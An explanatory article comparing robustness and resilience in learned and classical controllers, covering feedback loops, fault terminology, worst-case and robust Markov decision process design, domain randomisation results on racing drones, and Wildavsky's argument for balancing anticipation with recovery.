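# Resilience versus robustness for learned controllers facing unforeseen events

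## Controllers, disturbances and events nobody planned for

A controller is the rule that turns measurements of a system into actions on it. Controllers range from the simple one in a thermostat to the complicated one in an aircraft's autopilot, and many robots now run controllers learned through training rather than derived from an engineer's equations. Engineers call the thing under control the plant, whether it is a robot's body, an airframe or a power grid. Sooner or later a plant meets conditions its designers did not intend, and two properties describe how it fares. Robustness is keeping acceptable performance under every disturbance in a range stated beforehand. Resilience is regaining acceptable performance after an event has disrupted it. An engineer with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each. People disagree about that choice largely because they disagree about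 how fully anyone can specify in advance what might go wrong.

### The feedback loop

As a six-legged robot walks across a yard, its sensors measure the joint angles and the tilt of the body. The controller uses these measurements to compute a command for each motor. The motors move the legs, the body shifts, and the sensors measure again. This cycle of measuring, computing and acting is the feedback loop, and it runs many times a second. Feedback can correct an error without identifying its cause. If a gust tips the body to the left, the next tilt reading shows the change and the next command pushes the body back.

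When a six-legged robot loses a leg, the control loop keeps running. Commands to the missing leg do nothing, and commands to the other five are still computed as if it were helping to support the body. A correction that would have steadied the robot before may now tip it over.

Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, write one turn of the loop as an equation:

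$$x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + d(k), \qquad u(k) = \pi(x(k))$$

Here $x(k)$ is the state of the plant at step $k$ (for the robot, its position, angles and speeds), $u(k)$ is the action and $\pi$ is the controller. The function $f$ describes the physics of the plant, which change when the robot loses a leg, and $d(k)$ is a disturbance from outside, such as the gust.

An engineer builds a classical controller by writing down an approximate $f$ and deriving $\pi$ from it. In a learned controller, $\pi$ is usually a neural network, and reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward, often in simulation) sets its parameters. Nobody wrote the resulting rule, so engineers can't tell from inspecting it when it will work. Their confidence in it rests mostly on the situations covered in training and testing.

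Engineers also usually freeze the neural network once training ends. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski, 2025) describes this life cycle for mobile phone networks. Until some time $T_0$, the system collects observations and rewards and trains on them. After that, it acts on observations alone and ignores any further rewards. A frozen controller still reacts to a tilt because the feedback loop still runs, but it lacks online adaptation, which means changing the control rule during operation using data gathered during operation.

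### States, actions, probabilities, reward

The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a numerical reward $R(s, a)$ for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The controller is called a policy. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, often giving less weight to later rewards.

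For the robot, a state might be "front right leg raised, body level" and an action might be "plant the foot". The transition probabilities might be 97% for a firm footing and 3% for a slip. The reward might be the distance covered minus a penalty for falling.

Training uses the simulator's probabilities, which differ from those in the yard. If the simulator never removes a leg, every five-legged state has probability zero in training, so the policy has received no reward, good or bad, for any action in one. The sensors create a second gap. Matthiesen and colleagues assume that a controller receives only an observation from a space much smaller than the space of true states. Our robot has tilt and joint sensors, but it may well have none that detects how many legs are attached.

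### Disturbance, fault, distribution shift

The International Federation of Automatic Control's glossary, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, defines a disturbance as an unknown and uncontrolled input acting on a system, a fault as an unpermitted deviation of a system property or parameter from its usual condition, and a failure as a permanent interruption of the system's ability to do its job. A gust of wind is a disturbance, while a six-legged robot's loss of a leg is a fault. Whether that fault becomes a failure depends on how the controller uses the remaining five legs.

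Some writers use "disturbance" more broadly, to include faults. In *Disentangling Resilience from Robustness*, Zhu and Başar (2024) count faults as disturbances, along with noise and changes in the environment. This usage makes some sense, because a designer can prepare for faults in advance too. The uncertainty set, the stated range that a design is meant to withstand, can include both "any one motor up to 20% weaker" and "gusts up to a given speed".

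Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a controller receives in operation follow a different probability distribution from the inputs it was trained on. This can happen without any damage to the system. For example, an intact six-legged robot that trained on smooth floors undergoes a shift when it walks onto gravel.

A fault usually brings a shift with it, and Matthiesen and colleagues explain why the shift can be hard to interpret. The space of observations is much smaller than the space of true states, so normal operation and the disrupted condition map onto overlapping regions of observation space. No single reading identifies a missing leg. The controller receives an unusual combination of individually familiar readings, and a lost leg can resemble a steep slope, which calls for quite different footwork.

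### What the designers knew

A known risk is an event that the designers have listed and whose probability they can estimate decently, such as the failure of a motor whose maker publishes a failure rate. A known unknown is an event that the designers recognise but cannot quantify or do not properly understand. For example, they may know that dogs visit the yard but not how hard a dog can pull. An unknown unknown is an event that nobody has listed. Matthiesen and colleagues trace the popularity of these phrases to Donald Rumsfeld, the former US Secretary of Defense, and treat coping with unknown unknowns as a core capability of resilient systems.

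Zhu and Başar instead use the term "elastic events" for everything that calls for resilience, including both known unknowns and unknown unknowns. An event that the designers foresaw can also qualify if it is very improbable or if preventing it costs too much. A designer can therefore favour resilience without believing that the event was unforeseeable.

A black-swan event is a rare event of large consequence to which the designers' model gave almost no probability or weight. The name refers to the European assumption that all swans are white, which held until Europeans saw black ones in Australia. Rarity alone does not make an event a black swan. Matthiesen and colleagues point out that telecommunications engineers routinely anticipate and design for extremely rare errors. They also exclude frequent unanticipated events, since designers could have anticipated those through observation, and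 rare events that do little damage, since designers can ignore those.

Whether an event is a black swan therefore depends on the team's model. Losing a leg is a black swan for a team whose simulator includes only six-legged robots, but a team that builds mine-clearing robots lists it in the specification, even if legs come off at the same rate in both cases.

Such events are also called "30-sigma events", meaning observations thirty standard deviations from the average. Under the normal distribution, or bell curve, the chance of one is about $10^{-197}$, so an engineer who sees one should conclude that the bell curve was the wrong model. Matthiesen and colleagues describe the true probabilities of such events as essentially impossible to compute by scientific methods, for lack of data.

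Whether an event is a black swan depends on what the designers could have been expected to model. Once a kind of attack is common enough for people to remark on its frequency, it belongs in the designers' model, and a team that still leaves it out has made an ordinary mistake. Zhu and Başar write that black-swan events now occur more often because cyberattacks have become cheaper to launch, which is a fair observation about attacks but a poor use of the term "black swan".

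### The performance curve

A plot of performance against time shows the effect of a shock. For the robot, performance can be measured as walking speed. Speed stays at its normal level until the leg comes off. It then drops to a low point, may stay there a while, climbs as the robot settles into another gait, and levels out.

Writers divide this curve into different stages. Zhu and Başar use three: "ex ante" before the disruption, "interim" while the resilience mechanism responds to the damage, and "ex post" for recovering and then holding an acceptable level. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, use four: plan, absorb, recover and adapt. The older resilience triangle shows an instant drop followed by a steady climb. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised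 Machine Learning* (2023) criticises the triangle as too simple, because the performance of real infrastructure may sink gradually and then stay low for some time before restoration begins. This low period also matters for robots, where it is the time a fallen machine spends on its back before its performance starts to improve.

Performance need not return to its original level after a recovery. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) grades the end of a recovery on a scale from worse than the old state to better than new. A six-legged robot that loses a leg will probably end up slower than before, so a claim of recovery needs a threshold of acceptable performance, preferably set before the accident. Antifragility, the claimed property of improving because of shocks, is at the "better than new" end of the scale.

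Write $Q(t)$ for performance at time $t$, $Q_0$ for the normal level, $t_0$ for the moment of the event and $t_1$ for the moment when performance is acceptable again. Three quantities then summarise the dip:

- depth of the drop: $Q_0 - \min Q(t)$
- time to recover: $t_1 - t_0$
- area lost: $\int_{t_0}^{t_1} \big(Q_0 - Q(t)\big)\,dt$

*Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, adds rates to this list, meaning how steeply the curve falls and climbs.

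The area is the most popular single number, but a deep, short dip can have the same area as a shallow, long one. Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) warn of this in their paper on *RESMETRIC*, a software tool for computing such measures. Suppose the robot normally walks at 1 metre per second. In one accident it slows to 0.2 metres per second for 10 seconds and then recovers fully. In another it slows to 0.9 metres per second for 80 seconds. The area lost is 8 in both cases, so the robot ends up 8 metres behind schedule. The two accidents are equally bad on open ground, but the first is much worse if the robot is halfway across a road.

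All of these numbers also depend on where the dip begins and ends, which is debatable when the data are noisy. Strzoda and colleagues object that drawing the boundaries by hand makes the result depend on the analyst, so they trained classifiers to mark the stages automatically. The best of these gave resilience metrics with average errors below 1% on simulated wireless networks, the kind of system they had trained on. Under distribution shift, on a simulated airport, the average errors were between 1.65% and 9.56%.

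### Robustness and resilience on the curve

A controller is robust if its performance never falls below the lowest acceptable level for any disturbance in the uncertainty set. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025) explains that robustness in control theory presupposes a bounding set assumed beforehand. A guarantee for pushes of up to 50 newtons, for example, does not cover a push of 60. Resilience describes whether and how soon performance recovers after it has fallen below the acceptable level.

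The depth of a failure does not fit neatly under either robustness or resilience. Koenig and colleagues use "robustness" for the lowest level that performance reaches, even in a system that has clearly failed. A shallow failure is surely better than a deep one, and may be easier to recover from, but under the stricter definition a robot whose performance fell below the threshold was not robust to that event.

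Systems can also be classified by what the controller does instead of by what the curve does. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) treats resilience as an umbrella term that includes robustness. In its scheme, a robust system tolerates uncertainty without changing its decisions or configuration, while an adaptable system changes them. This division does not match the one based on the curve. A frozen controller whose training included getting up after a fall can recover from one without any online adaptation. A controller that adapts quickly enough might keep performance above the line even when the robot loses a leg.

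### Two senses of "resilience"

Proverbio and colleagues report that "resilience" has as many as 70 definitions. Much of the confusion in work on controllers comes from two of its senses. One is the recovery of lost performance after a disturbance. The other is the size of the largest disturbance that a system can absorb and still do what it should. Ecologists have long used the word in this second sense, for the size of the shock that an ecosystem can take without tipping into a different regime. For a controller that is fixed while it runs, however, that size is a measure of robustness.

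Ait Si and colleagues define resilience for requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that extend over time, such as "reach the target by step 50" or "never touch an obstacle". Given such a requirement $\psi$ and a starting state $x$, their resilience metric is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which some choice of controller parameters makes every possible trajectory satisfy $\psi$, as long as no component of the disturbance exceeds $\varepsilon$ at any step. If no controller meets the requirement even without disturbances, the resilience is zero. The metric is in effect the size of the largest uncertainty set that a controller can be robust against. Ait Si and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier work used "resilience" to mean restoration after extreme and rare events.

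Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, count disturbances, whereas Ait Si and colleagues measure their size. They work with Markov decision processes in which a disturbance can override the chosen action, as when wind pushes a drone sideways while its controller is commanding it upwards. A path close to the trees reaches the target in calm air, but one gust can cause a crash that a path with a buffer would avoid. The "breaking point" of a strategy is the minimum number of such overrides needed to push its probability of success below a required level. This number depends on how the overrides are counted. In one small example, it is 2 in the worst case and 1.1 in expectation, because an adversary can do enough damage by always interfering once and only occasionally a second time.

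Neither score measures what the robot or the drone does after the requirement breaks. Requirements with deadlines are a partial exception. If the robot must reach the charging station by step 50, it can stumble at step 10, get up again and still arrive on time, so a controller can score well partly by recovering.

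## The case for robustness: guarantee performance before deployment

Supporters of robustness accept a score that ignores what happens after the first failure, because they intend to prevent that failure. A lander that hits the Moon at full speed cannot recover, and a robot that falls on someone has done its harm before it gets up again. Even when repair is possible, it takes time and money that prevention would have saved. Engineers can also prove a robustness bound, test it in simulation and redesign the controller if the bound is too weak, all before anyone stands near the machine.

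Zhu and Başar express the ideal in a toy model with two modes, working and failed. Let $\phi_{WF}$ be the probability that an event moves the system from working to failed. If a designer could make this probability zero for every event, the system would never fail and resilience would be unnecessary. Zhu and Başar think such a system either doesn't exist or costs too much. The case for robustness can still rest on the weaker claim that money is usually better spent on lowering $\phi_{WF}$ than on resilience.

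### Designing against the worst case

Robust control theory turns this aim into a calculation. The engineer first chooses an uncertainty set $D$, such as all gusts up to 15 metres per second. For each candidate controller $\pi$, she finds the member of $D$ that does the most damage, as measured by a cost $J$ (for a walking robot, perhaps tilt plus motor effort). She then picks the controller whose worst cost is smallest:

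$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{d \in D} \; J(\pi, d)$$

Suppose a brisk gait has a loss of 2 in calm air and 10 in the strongest gust, while a low, wide gait has a loss of 4 in calm air and 5 in the gust. The minimax rule selects the low gait because its worst-case loss is 5 rather than 10. It ignores how rare the gust is because the formula contains no probabilities. This appeals to anyone who worries about rare events and doubts estimates of their probability, provided that those events are in the set of conditions the rule considers.

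The formula also describes a zero-sum game, in which the controller tries to lower the cost and an imaginary opponent, "nature", tries to raise it by the same amount. Zhu and Başar borrow a distinction from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, between two kinds of opponent. His "Manichean devil" is cunning and deceives, while his "Augustinian devil" stands for chance and disorder that keep to the rules. Robust control is a game against the Augustinian devil, and the uncertainty set defines the rules. A controller that can handle an opponent who picks the most harmful gust in the set can handle every other gust in it, even though real weather doesn't search for the worst one.

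H-infinity control is the classic version of this game. It limits how strongly the system can amplify a disturbance. Let $w$ be the disturbance and $y$ the quantities that the engineer wants to keep small, such as tilt and motor effort. The energy of a signal is the sum of its squared values over time, and the H-infinity norm compares the two energies in the worst case:

$$\|T_\pi\|_\infty = \sup_{w \neq 0} \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k |y_k|^2}{\sum_k |w_k|^2}}$$

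Here $T_\pi$ maps disturbance to output when controller $\pi$ is running, and *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes its norm as the worst-case gain. If the norm is 2, a gust of energy 9 produces an output of energy 36 at most, whatever its timing. The bound limits total output energy, so it doesn't distinguish one sharp lurch from a long wobble of equal energy. Engineers choose an acceptable ceiling for the norm and look for any controller that stays below it, as *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) explains. They typically don't search for the smallest achievable norm.

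For a linear plant whose full state the controller can measure, a simple controller that makes each action a fixed weighted sum of the measurements solves the worst-case problem. *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* (2026) recounts this classical result and adds that there was long no theoretical guarantee that policy optimisation, which gradually improves a controller's parameters, would find a good solution. Even in the best-understood case, then, it was easier to prove that a good controller exists than to prove that training would find it.

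### A guarantee computed before flight

In *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing*, Kamath, Vinod and colleagues (2025) worked through a full design for a simulated lunar lander. Their controller uses equations of motion and is not trained. Its uncertainty set covers errors in the lander's thrust and in its estimates of its position and velocity. The position error starts at 30 metres (three standard deviations) and shrinks to 1.5 metres as the lander nears the ground.

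These errors follow bell curves, which put no limit on an error's size, so there is no strict worst case to design against. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the curves with bounded sets, large enough that the lander would reach its target conditions with a probability of 95%. Before the flight, a computer works backwards from the landing site. It finds every state from which some thrust command brings the lander to the site despite any error in the set, then every state from which some command leads into that first group, and so on in 15-second steps back to the start of the descent. During the descent, the lander only has to pick a command that takes it into the next stored group of states.

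All 100 simulated descents ended within the target conditions. If the true success rate were exactly 95%, a perfect run of 100 would have a probability of about 0.6%, so the design is almost certainly more cautious than requested. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to approximations that err on the safe side, such as assuming the worst possible error at every step and ignoring how errors at different times depend on each other. However, the simulated errors came from the same bell curves that defined the uncertainty set, so the test supports the calculation but does not show whether a real lander's sensors behave as modeled.

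### The robust Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the minimax formula. An ordinary Markov decision process has one set of transition probabilities $P$. A robust one has an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of many possible transition models, and the designer maximises the return under the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; R(\pi, P)$$

$R(\pi, P)$ is the expected sum of rewards when policy $\pi$ runs under model $P$, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the idea to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

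A small example adapted from Grand-Clément (2026), *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows what the formula does. A robot reaches a fork once. The left path is firm with probability $p$ and the right path with probability $1 - p$, and the designer knows only that $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Going left guarantees a 30% chance of firm ground, and going right guarantees 20%. Tossing a fair coin gives 50% whatever $p$ is, and no other policy guarantees more. But if $p$ is really 0.8, the coin gives a 50% chance when going left would have given 80%. Grand-Clément also notes that random choices can be hard to explain to practitioners, which is probably true of this robot's coin toss.

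Finding the worst model is difficult when every state's probabilities depend on every other's. Most work therefore assumes rectangularity, which means that nature may choose the probabilities separately for each state or for each pair of state and action. In the second case, the designer can compute the value $V(s)$ of each state by solving many small problems:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \; \min_{P_{s,a}} \; \sum_{s'} P_{s,a}(s') \, \big[ r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \big]$$

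The algorithm starts from a guess for $V$, applies the formula to every state and repeats until the values settle. However, this convenient method also gives nature more power. At the fork, nature could now give the left path a 30% chance and the right path a 20% chance at the same time, although no single $p$ produces both. The coin toss then guarantees only 25%, so the best policy is to go left, which guarantees 30%.

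The shape of the uncertainty set can matter as well as its size. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compared a set that treats the states separately with one that links them. A policy designed without considering uncertainty had a worst-case reward of 31.51 under the first set and 35.63 under the second. A policy designed for the first set raised the worst-case reward under that set to 38.69, possibly by giving up performance under other plausible models.

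### Training against an adversary and in many simulators

A robot's angles and speeds vary continuously, so designers can't list all its states and solve for the worst case in each. Adversarial training approximates the game instead. The controller learns to lower the cost while a second neural network, the adversary, chooses disturbances and learns to raise it. *Taming the Adversary* notes that an adversary with no limit can keep raising the cost by making its disturbances larger, and the controller then learns nothing useful. The paper's solution, modeled on H-infinity control, is to score the cost relative to the size of the disturbance. Even when this training succeeds, the worst disturbance the adversary finds may not be the worst in the set.

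Domain randomisation dispenses with the adversary. Engineers train the controller in many simulators, each with its own randomly drawn masses, friction, motor strengths and delays. In its usual form the method maximises the average return over these simulators:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p} \big[ R(\pi, P_\theta) \big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the drawn parameters. An average is a weaker aim than a minimum, because the controller can do badly in a few simulators if it gains enough in the rest. Theory offers limited help. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), all known bounds on the gap between simulation and reality under domain randomisation assume a finite number of actions or something stricter, and most robots choose from a continuous range. Domain randomisation thus belongs to the robust camp in spirit, but its support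 comes from experiments.

The experimental support is fairly strong. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomisation survived about as often in simulation as policies trained with it, but on the physical robot, such policies vibrated strongly and fell immediately.

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured both the benefit and the downside on real racing drones. They modelled a 3-inch and a 5-inch quadcopter and trained a set of small neural networks for each, randomly varying the physical parameters by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30% of their measured values. They also trained one "general" network on ranges wide enough to include both drones. Each network trained for 100 million simulated steps, then made three 12-second flights on a real figure-eight course with seven gates. The results for the 5-inch drone were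 as follows.

| Training range | Mean speed, real flights | Gates passed per real flight | Simulated crash rate, 5-inch drone | Simulated crash rate, 3-inch drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.3 m/s | 8–13 | 2.0% | 100% |
| 10% | 8.7 m/s | 46–47 | 1.5% | 100% |
| 20% | 8.1 m/s | 48–49 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 30% | 7.0 m/s | 41–42 | 0.1% | 100% |
| General | 7.8 m/s | 46 | 1.2% | 5.4% |

The network trained without variation was the fastest in simulation, at about 11.3 metres per second, but it soon began missing gates on the real drone. Training with a 10% range of variation was enough to fix this. Widening the range from 10% to 30% reduced crashes in simulation but cut the real speed by about a fifth. Three flights per network is a small sample, but the flights of each network trained with variation were nearly identical, even as the battery ran down.

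The general network trained on wider ranges for most parameters than the 30% network did, yet it flew faster on this drone. One possible reason is that its training kept the strengths of the four motors close to each other, while the 30% scheme appears to have varied them separately and so produced unrealistic, lopsided drones. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy the wrong behavior.

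### Does variety in training help with unseen events?

Some advocates of exposure hope it will also make systems reliable outside the training range. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) observe that real environments have long tails of rare cases. A self-driving car may meet a stop sign printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Systems trained on petabytes of driving data still fail on rare road scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose exposing systems to simulated shocks and altered inputs. They expect a system to become more robust as it meets more unusual situations, including ones that ordinary training data hardly contain. They also suggest that preparing for an adversary's worst cases may help with worst cases that arise by chance.

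The main question is whether such experience carries over to situations left out of training. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, tested a mild form of this transfer in simulation. They trained three learning algorithms on 18 control tasks, with five levels of variation from none to "extensive". In one set of test environments, masses were 15 to 30% above or below normal, with similar shifts in damping, friction, motor strength and limb length. "Narrow" training kept masses within 15% of normal, so these tests were outside its range, while "broad" training covered them.

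When a simulated finger had to spin an object, narrow training did well with all three algorithms, even outside its range, which gives the hope some support. But broad and extensive training didn't consistently beat narrower training, even though both covered the test conditions. Hamed and colleagues explain that more variety makes the task harder to learn and gives the controller less experience of each condition. Their comparison used the best of several training runs and no physical robots, so the results may overstate how well every method works.

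Power grid operators follow the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any one line. *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems* (Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) applied this criterion to neural networks that predict how power flows through a grid. These networks don't control the grid, but a controller that relied on them would inherit their errors. Networks trained on varied loads in an intact grid typically made errors 10 to 100 times larger once a line was removed. On a standard 14-node grid, the lowest mean squared error rose from 0.051 to 1.467. Training on varied loads had evidently not prepared the networks for a change in the grid's layout.

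When Dogoulis and colleagues gave each training case a 10% chance of a missing line, errors on new cases fell to between 0.067 and 0.122. Even with a 1% chance, the best network's error fell to 0.137. But a 14-node grid has only about 20 lines, so most test cases probably combined a line loss seen in training with different loads. Training on failures worked very well for the kind of event the engineers had thought to include. Neither study gives much reason to expect that a walking policy trained on varied masses and floors will cope with a lost leg.

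### The price of caution

A controller that must do well across a large set of conditions will often do worse than necessary in ordinary ones. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* describes how a policy trained on widely different dynamics may favour actions that are safe in all of them, and so act too cautiously even on the normal robot. This can cause failure in tasks that need speed or precision.

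*GzDRL* (2026) illustrates the tradeoff with a simulated quadcopter that balances an inverted pendulum. Varying mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10% lowered the average reward during training from 428 to 398. On 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, the policy trained with variation scored 643, while the policy trained without it scored 440. Rewards ranged widely within each group, but losing 7% in training to gain 46% under variation is worthwhile for anyone who expects variation. It is probably not worthwhile for a machine that almost always runs under normal conditions, unless failures are very expensive.

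Better measurement can reduce the performance that a controller gives up for robustness. The robotics text recommends that engineers first measure the plant's important dynamics as accurately as practical and then randomise only what remains uncertain. This works for a motor's strength, which engineers can measure on a test bench. It helps less with gusts and doesn't help with events that nobody has thought of.

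The second drawback is that the guarantee holds only within the uncertainty set. Outside it, performance may decline gradually or collapse, and the minimax formula does not indicate which. Every network tuned to one of the two drones, including those trained with 30% variation, crashed in at least 99.8% of simulated runs on the other. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit by using "robust" for uncertainty that the designers have modelled and "resilient" for the rest.

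### Larger sets, margins and spare parts

Defenders of robustness can reply that a designer who fears an event outside the set should enlarge the set. The designer can add the lost leg to the simulator, just as the lost line was added to the training data. This is often right, and it turns many supposed surprises into ordinary specifications. But someone has to think of the event first, and critics of robustness argue that nobody can foresee the worst ones.

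Physics also limits how large the set can be. A motor that can push with 50 newtons can't hold its position against a steady shove of 60, however clever its controller. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) derives formulas for the size of disturbance beyond which no robust controller exists. H-infinity control has a similar limit, which is easiest to see when nature pays a price $s$ for each unit of disturbance energy:

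$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{d} \; \sum_t \Big( \text{cost}_t - s \, \|d_t\|^2 \Big)$$

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026) explains that a lower penalty on disturbances allows stronger disturbances and leads to a more conservative controller. Below a certain penalty, every controller has an infinite worst-case cost, so the design problem has no solution.

Another reply is to add margins by designing for somewhat more than anyone expects. The lander's planner, for instance, reserves enough thrust to keep the command plus the largest thrust error in the set within the engine's limits. Margins protect well against a familiar disturbance that is stronger than planned, but they help much less against a different kind of event, since an allowance for gusts does not compensate for the loss of a leg.

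Redundancy is the most persuasive reply because it doesn't depend on knowing what caused a failure. A spare power line is useful whether a storm, a falling tree or a saboteur took out the first, and a robot that can walk on any five of its six legs can keep walking however it lost the other. Designers still have to decide how many simultaneous losses to cover, and the number of cases grows quickly. A grid with 200 lines can lose one line in 200 ways, two lines in 19,900 ways and three in about 1.3 million. Zhu and Başar accept that protecting a critical energy system against double failures may be worth the expense. But they think complete protection against deliberate attack costs too much, because the defender has to close every weakness when an attacker needs to find only one.

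## The case for resilience: expect failure and prepare to repair it

If defenders can't close every weakness, some failures will happen, and additional money may do more good if it is spent on recovery. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made an early version of this argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing harms, from resilience, which means coping with harms once they have appeared and learning from them. He accepted that a society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but he thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

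### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky had defended this view nine years earlier, when the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania looked like evidence for more prevention. He dated *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*, four days after the accident. In it he argued that critics of nuclear power wanted "trial without error", a rule under which nobody may start anything new without a guarantee against harm. To give that guarantee, someone would have to prove a negative by ruling out one imagined accident after another, and people can imagine far more accidents than have happened. He thought the steam engine would have failed this test, because first models are rarely reliable and become safer as people find and fix their faults.

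He also claims that anticipation can make the remaining surprises worse. Guarding against every possible risk costs so much that small organisations drop out. The large ones tend to respond slowly and all in the same way, and they have already spent on prevention what they would need for the response. Foreseen accidents become rarer, but an unforeseen one is more likely to be a catastrophe. In Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Walter Olson quotes a related claim from the 1988 book that a system loses its ability to adapt to new dangers if its parts never face risks.

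A warehouse owner could make this mistake by spending the whole budget on preventing slips in one robot model and running the same controller on all 200 machines. Slips would become very rare, but a flaw in the controller could stop every robot at once, leaving no other model to carry the goods and no money for a repair crew. In energy policy, Wildavsky wanted a country to avoid relying on any single source, guard only against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and counter the rest as they occurred. He said he would limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate.

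He did not reject anticipation. The letter describes the choice as one of balance, because leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) argue in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that the balance should tip towards anticipation when the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, since people then need to foresee the difficulties they could not recover from. By this test, the lunar lander is a clear case for anticipation, and a delivery robot that may topple onto a lawn is a case for resilience. A power grid in which one failed line overloads the next is closer to the lander, even though a single line is cheap.

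In a review of *Searching for Safety*, Katzman (1988) thought anticipation worked well for familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic. For unfamiliar ones, he thought it was difficult or impossible, so a generic capacity to respond may be more cost-effective. His reasoning conflicts with Wildavsky and Weiner's test when a technology is unfamiliar and its failure would be irrecoverable, as with a new kind of learned controller on its first passenger flight. Their test favors anticipation there, but Katzman's reasoning implies that anticipation will not work well. The sensible response is probably to run early trials where a crash would do little harm.

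The argument also applies less well to machines, because Wildavsky was writing about societies, in which many people try things, some fail, and the others learn from the failures. A single robot that destroys itself learns nothing. A fleet that pools its data is a better match, but if its controllers are frozen, someone must retrain them before the other robots benefit from the accident.

### The argument step by step

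Applied to controllers, the case for resilience has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some damaging events lie outside any list that designers can write.
2. Preventing failure under every event on the list costs too much.
3. A general capacity to repair also helps with events that nobody listed.
4. Designers should therefore move some effort from prevention to repair.

The argument doesn't require unlisted events to be common. Let $p_{\text{listed}}$ and $p_{\text{unlisted}}$ be the yearly chances of a failure from each kind of event, and let $L$ be the average loss from a failure. If the chances are small, then roughly

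$$\text{expected yearly loss} = (p_{\text{listed}} + p_{\text{unlisted}}) \times L$$

Suppose the chance of failure is 4% from listed events and 1% from unlisted ones. Prevention that halves the listed part lowers the total from 5% to 3%, a cut of 40%. The next three halvings cut the remaining total by a third, a quarter and a sixth, because work on listed events doesn't reduce the 1%. Suppose also that halving $L$ through better repair costs as much as two of these halvings. At the start, prevention is better, since two halvings cut the expected loss by 60% and repair cuts it by 50%. After that, repair is better, since two more halvings would cut the remaining loss by only 37.5%. So a designer should begin with prevention and switch to repair as prevention becomes less productive, which fits Wildavsky's talk of balance.

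This arithmetic assumes that repair works as well after an unlisted event as after a listed one. It is reasonable to expect this to be partly true, because many different causes produce the same few kinds of damage. A gust, a dog and a kerb can all leave a robot on its back, and the same routine can get it up in each case. The designers therefore need a list of damaged conditions rather than a list of causes, and the list of conditions is probably much shorter. But that list can also be incomplete. For example, a routine that pushes off with a particular leg will fail if the robot has lost that leg.

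Like repair, redundancy doesn't depend on what caused the failure. So a defender of robustness can accept that some events are unforeseen and still prefer prevention.

Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, disputes the link between unknown threats and resilience more directly. He finds resilience and ordinary risk analysis and reduction comparably suitable for such threats. He gives Venice during the Black Death as an example where either approach could work. For his other two examples, artificial intelligence and extraterrestrials, he suggests that lowering the probability of the threat may be more effective than increasing resilience.

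Limiting exposure lowers the probability of events that no one can describe in advance. An owner who keeps the robot out of the yard protects it from everything in the yard, including things she has never thought of. Speed limits, fences and restricted operating hours all prevent some unlisted failures. They also make the robot less useful, and any comparison with repair has to include that loss of usefulness.

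### Elastic and inelastic events

Zhu and Başar, working in control engineering, reach a position close to Wildavsky's. They credit Sepulchre's 2023 editorial, *Robust performance? Resilient safety!*, with the point that resilience involves distinct questions that robust control does not answer.

Zhu and Başar compare robustness to the body's innate defences against illness, and resilience to how it learns to fight a virus after infection. They use three stages (ex ante, interim and ex post) to describe when robustness and resilience each come into play.

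For a six-legged robot, the ex ante stage might include a wide stance that resists gusts. In the interim stage, after an accident, the robot detects that one leg no longer responds and stops walking. In the ex post stage, it finds a gait that uses the other five legs. Some recovery tools aren't controllers. Zhu and Başar, for example, count insurance against cyberattacks as an ex post measure, although the money may arrive months after the attack. Much of the work of resilience takes place before the event, because a robot can stop and search for another gait only if its engineers have already given it a way to do so.

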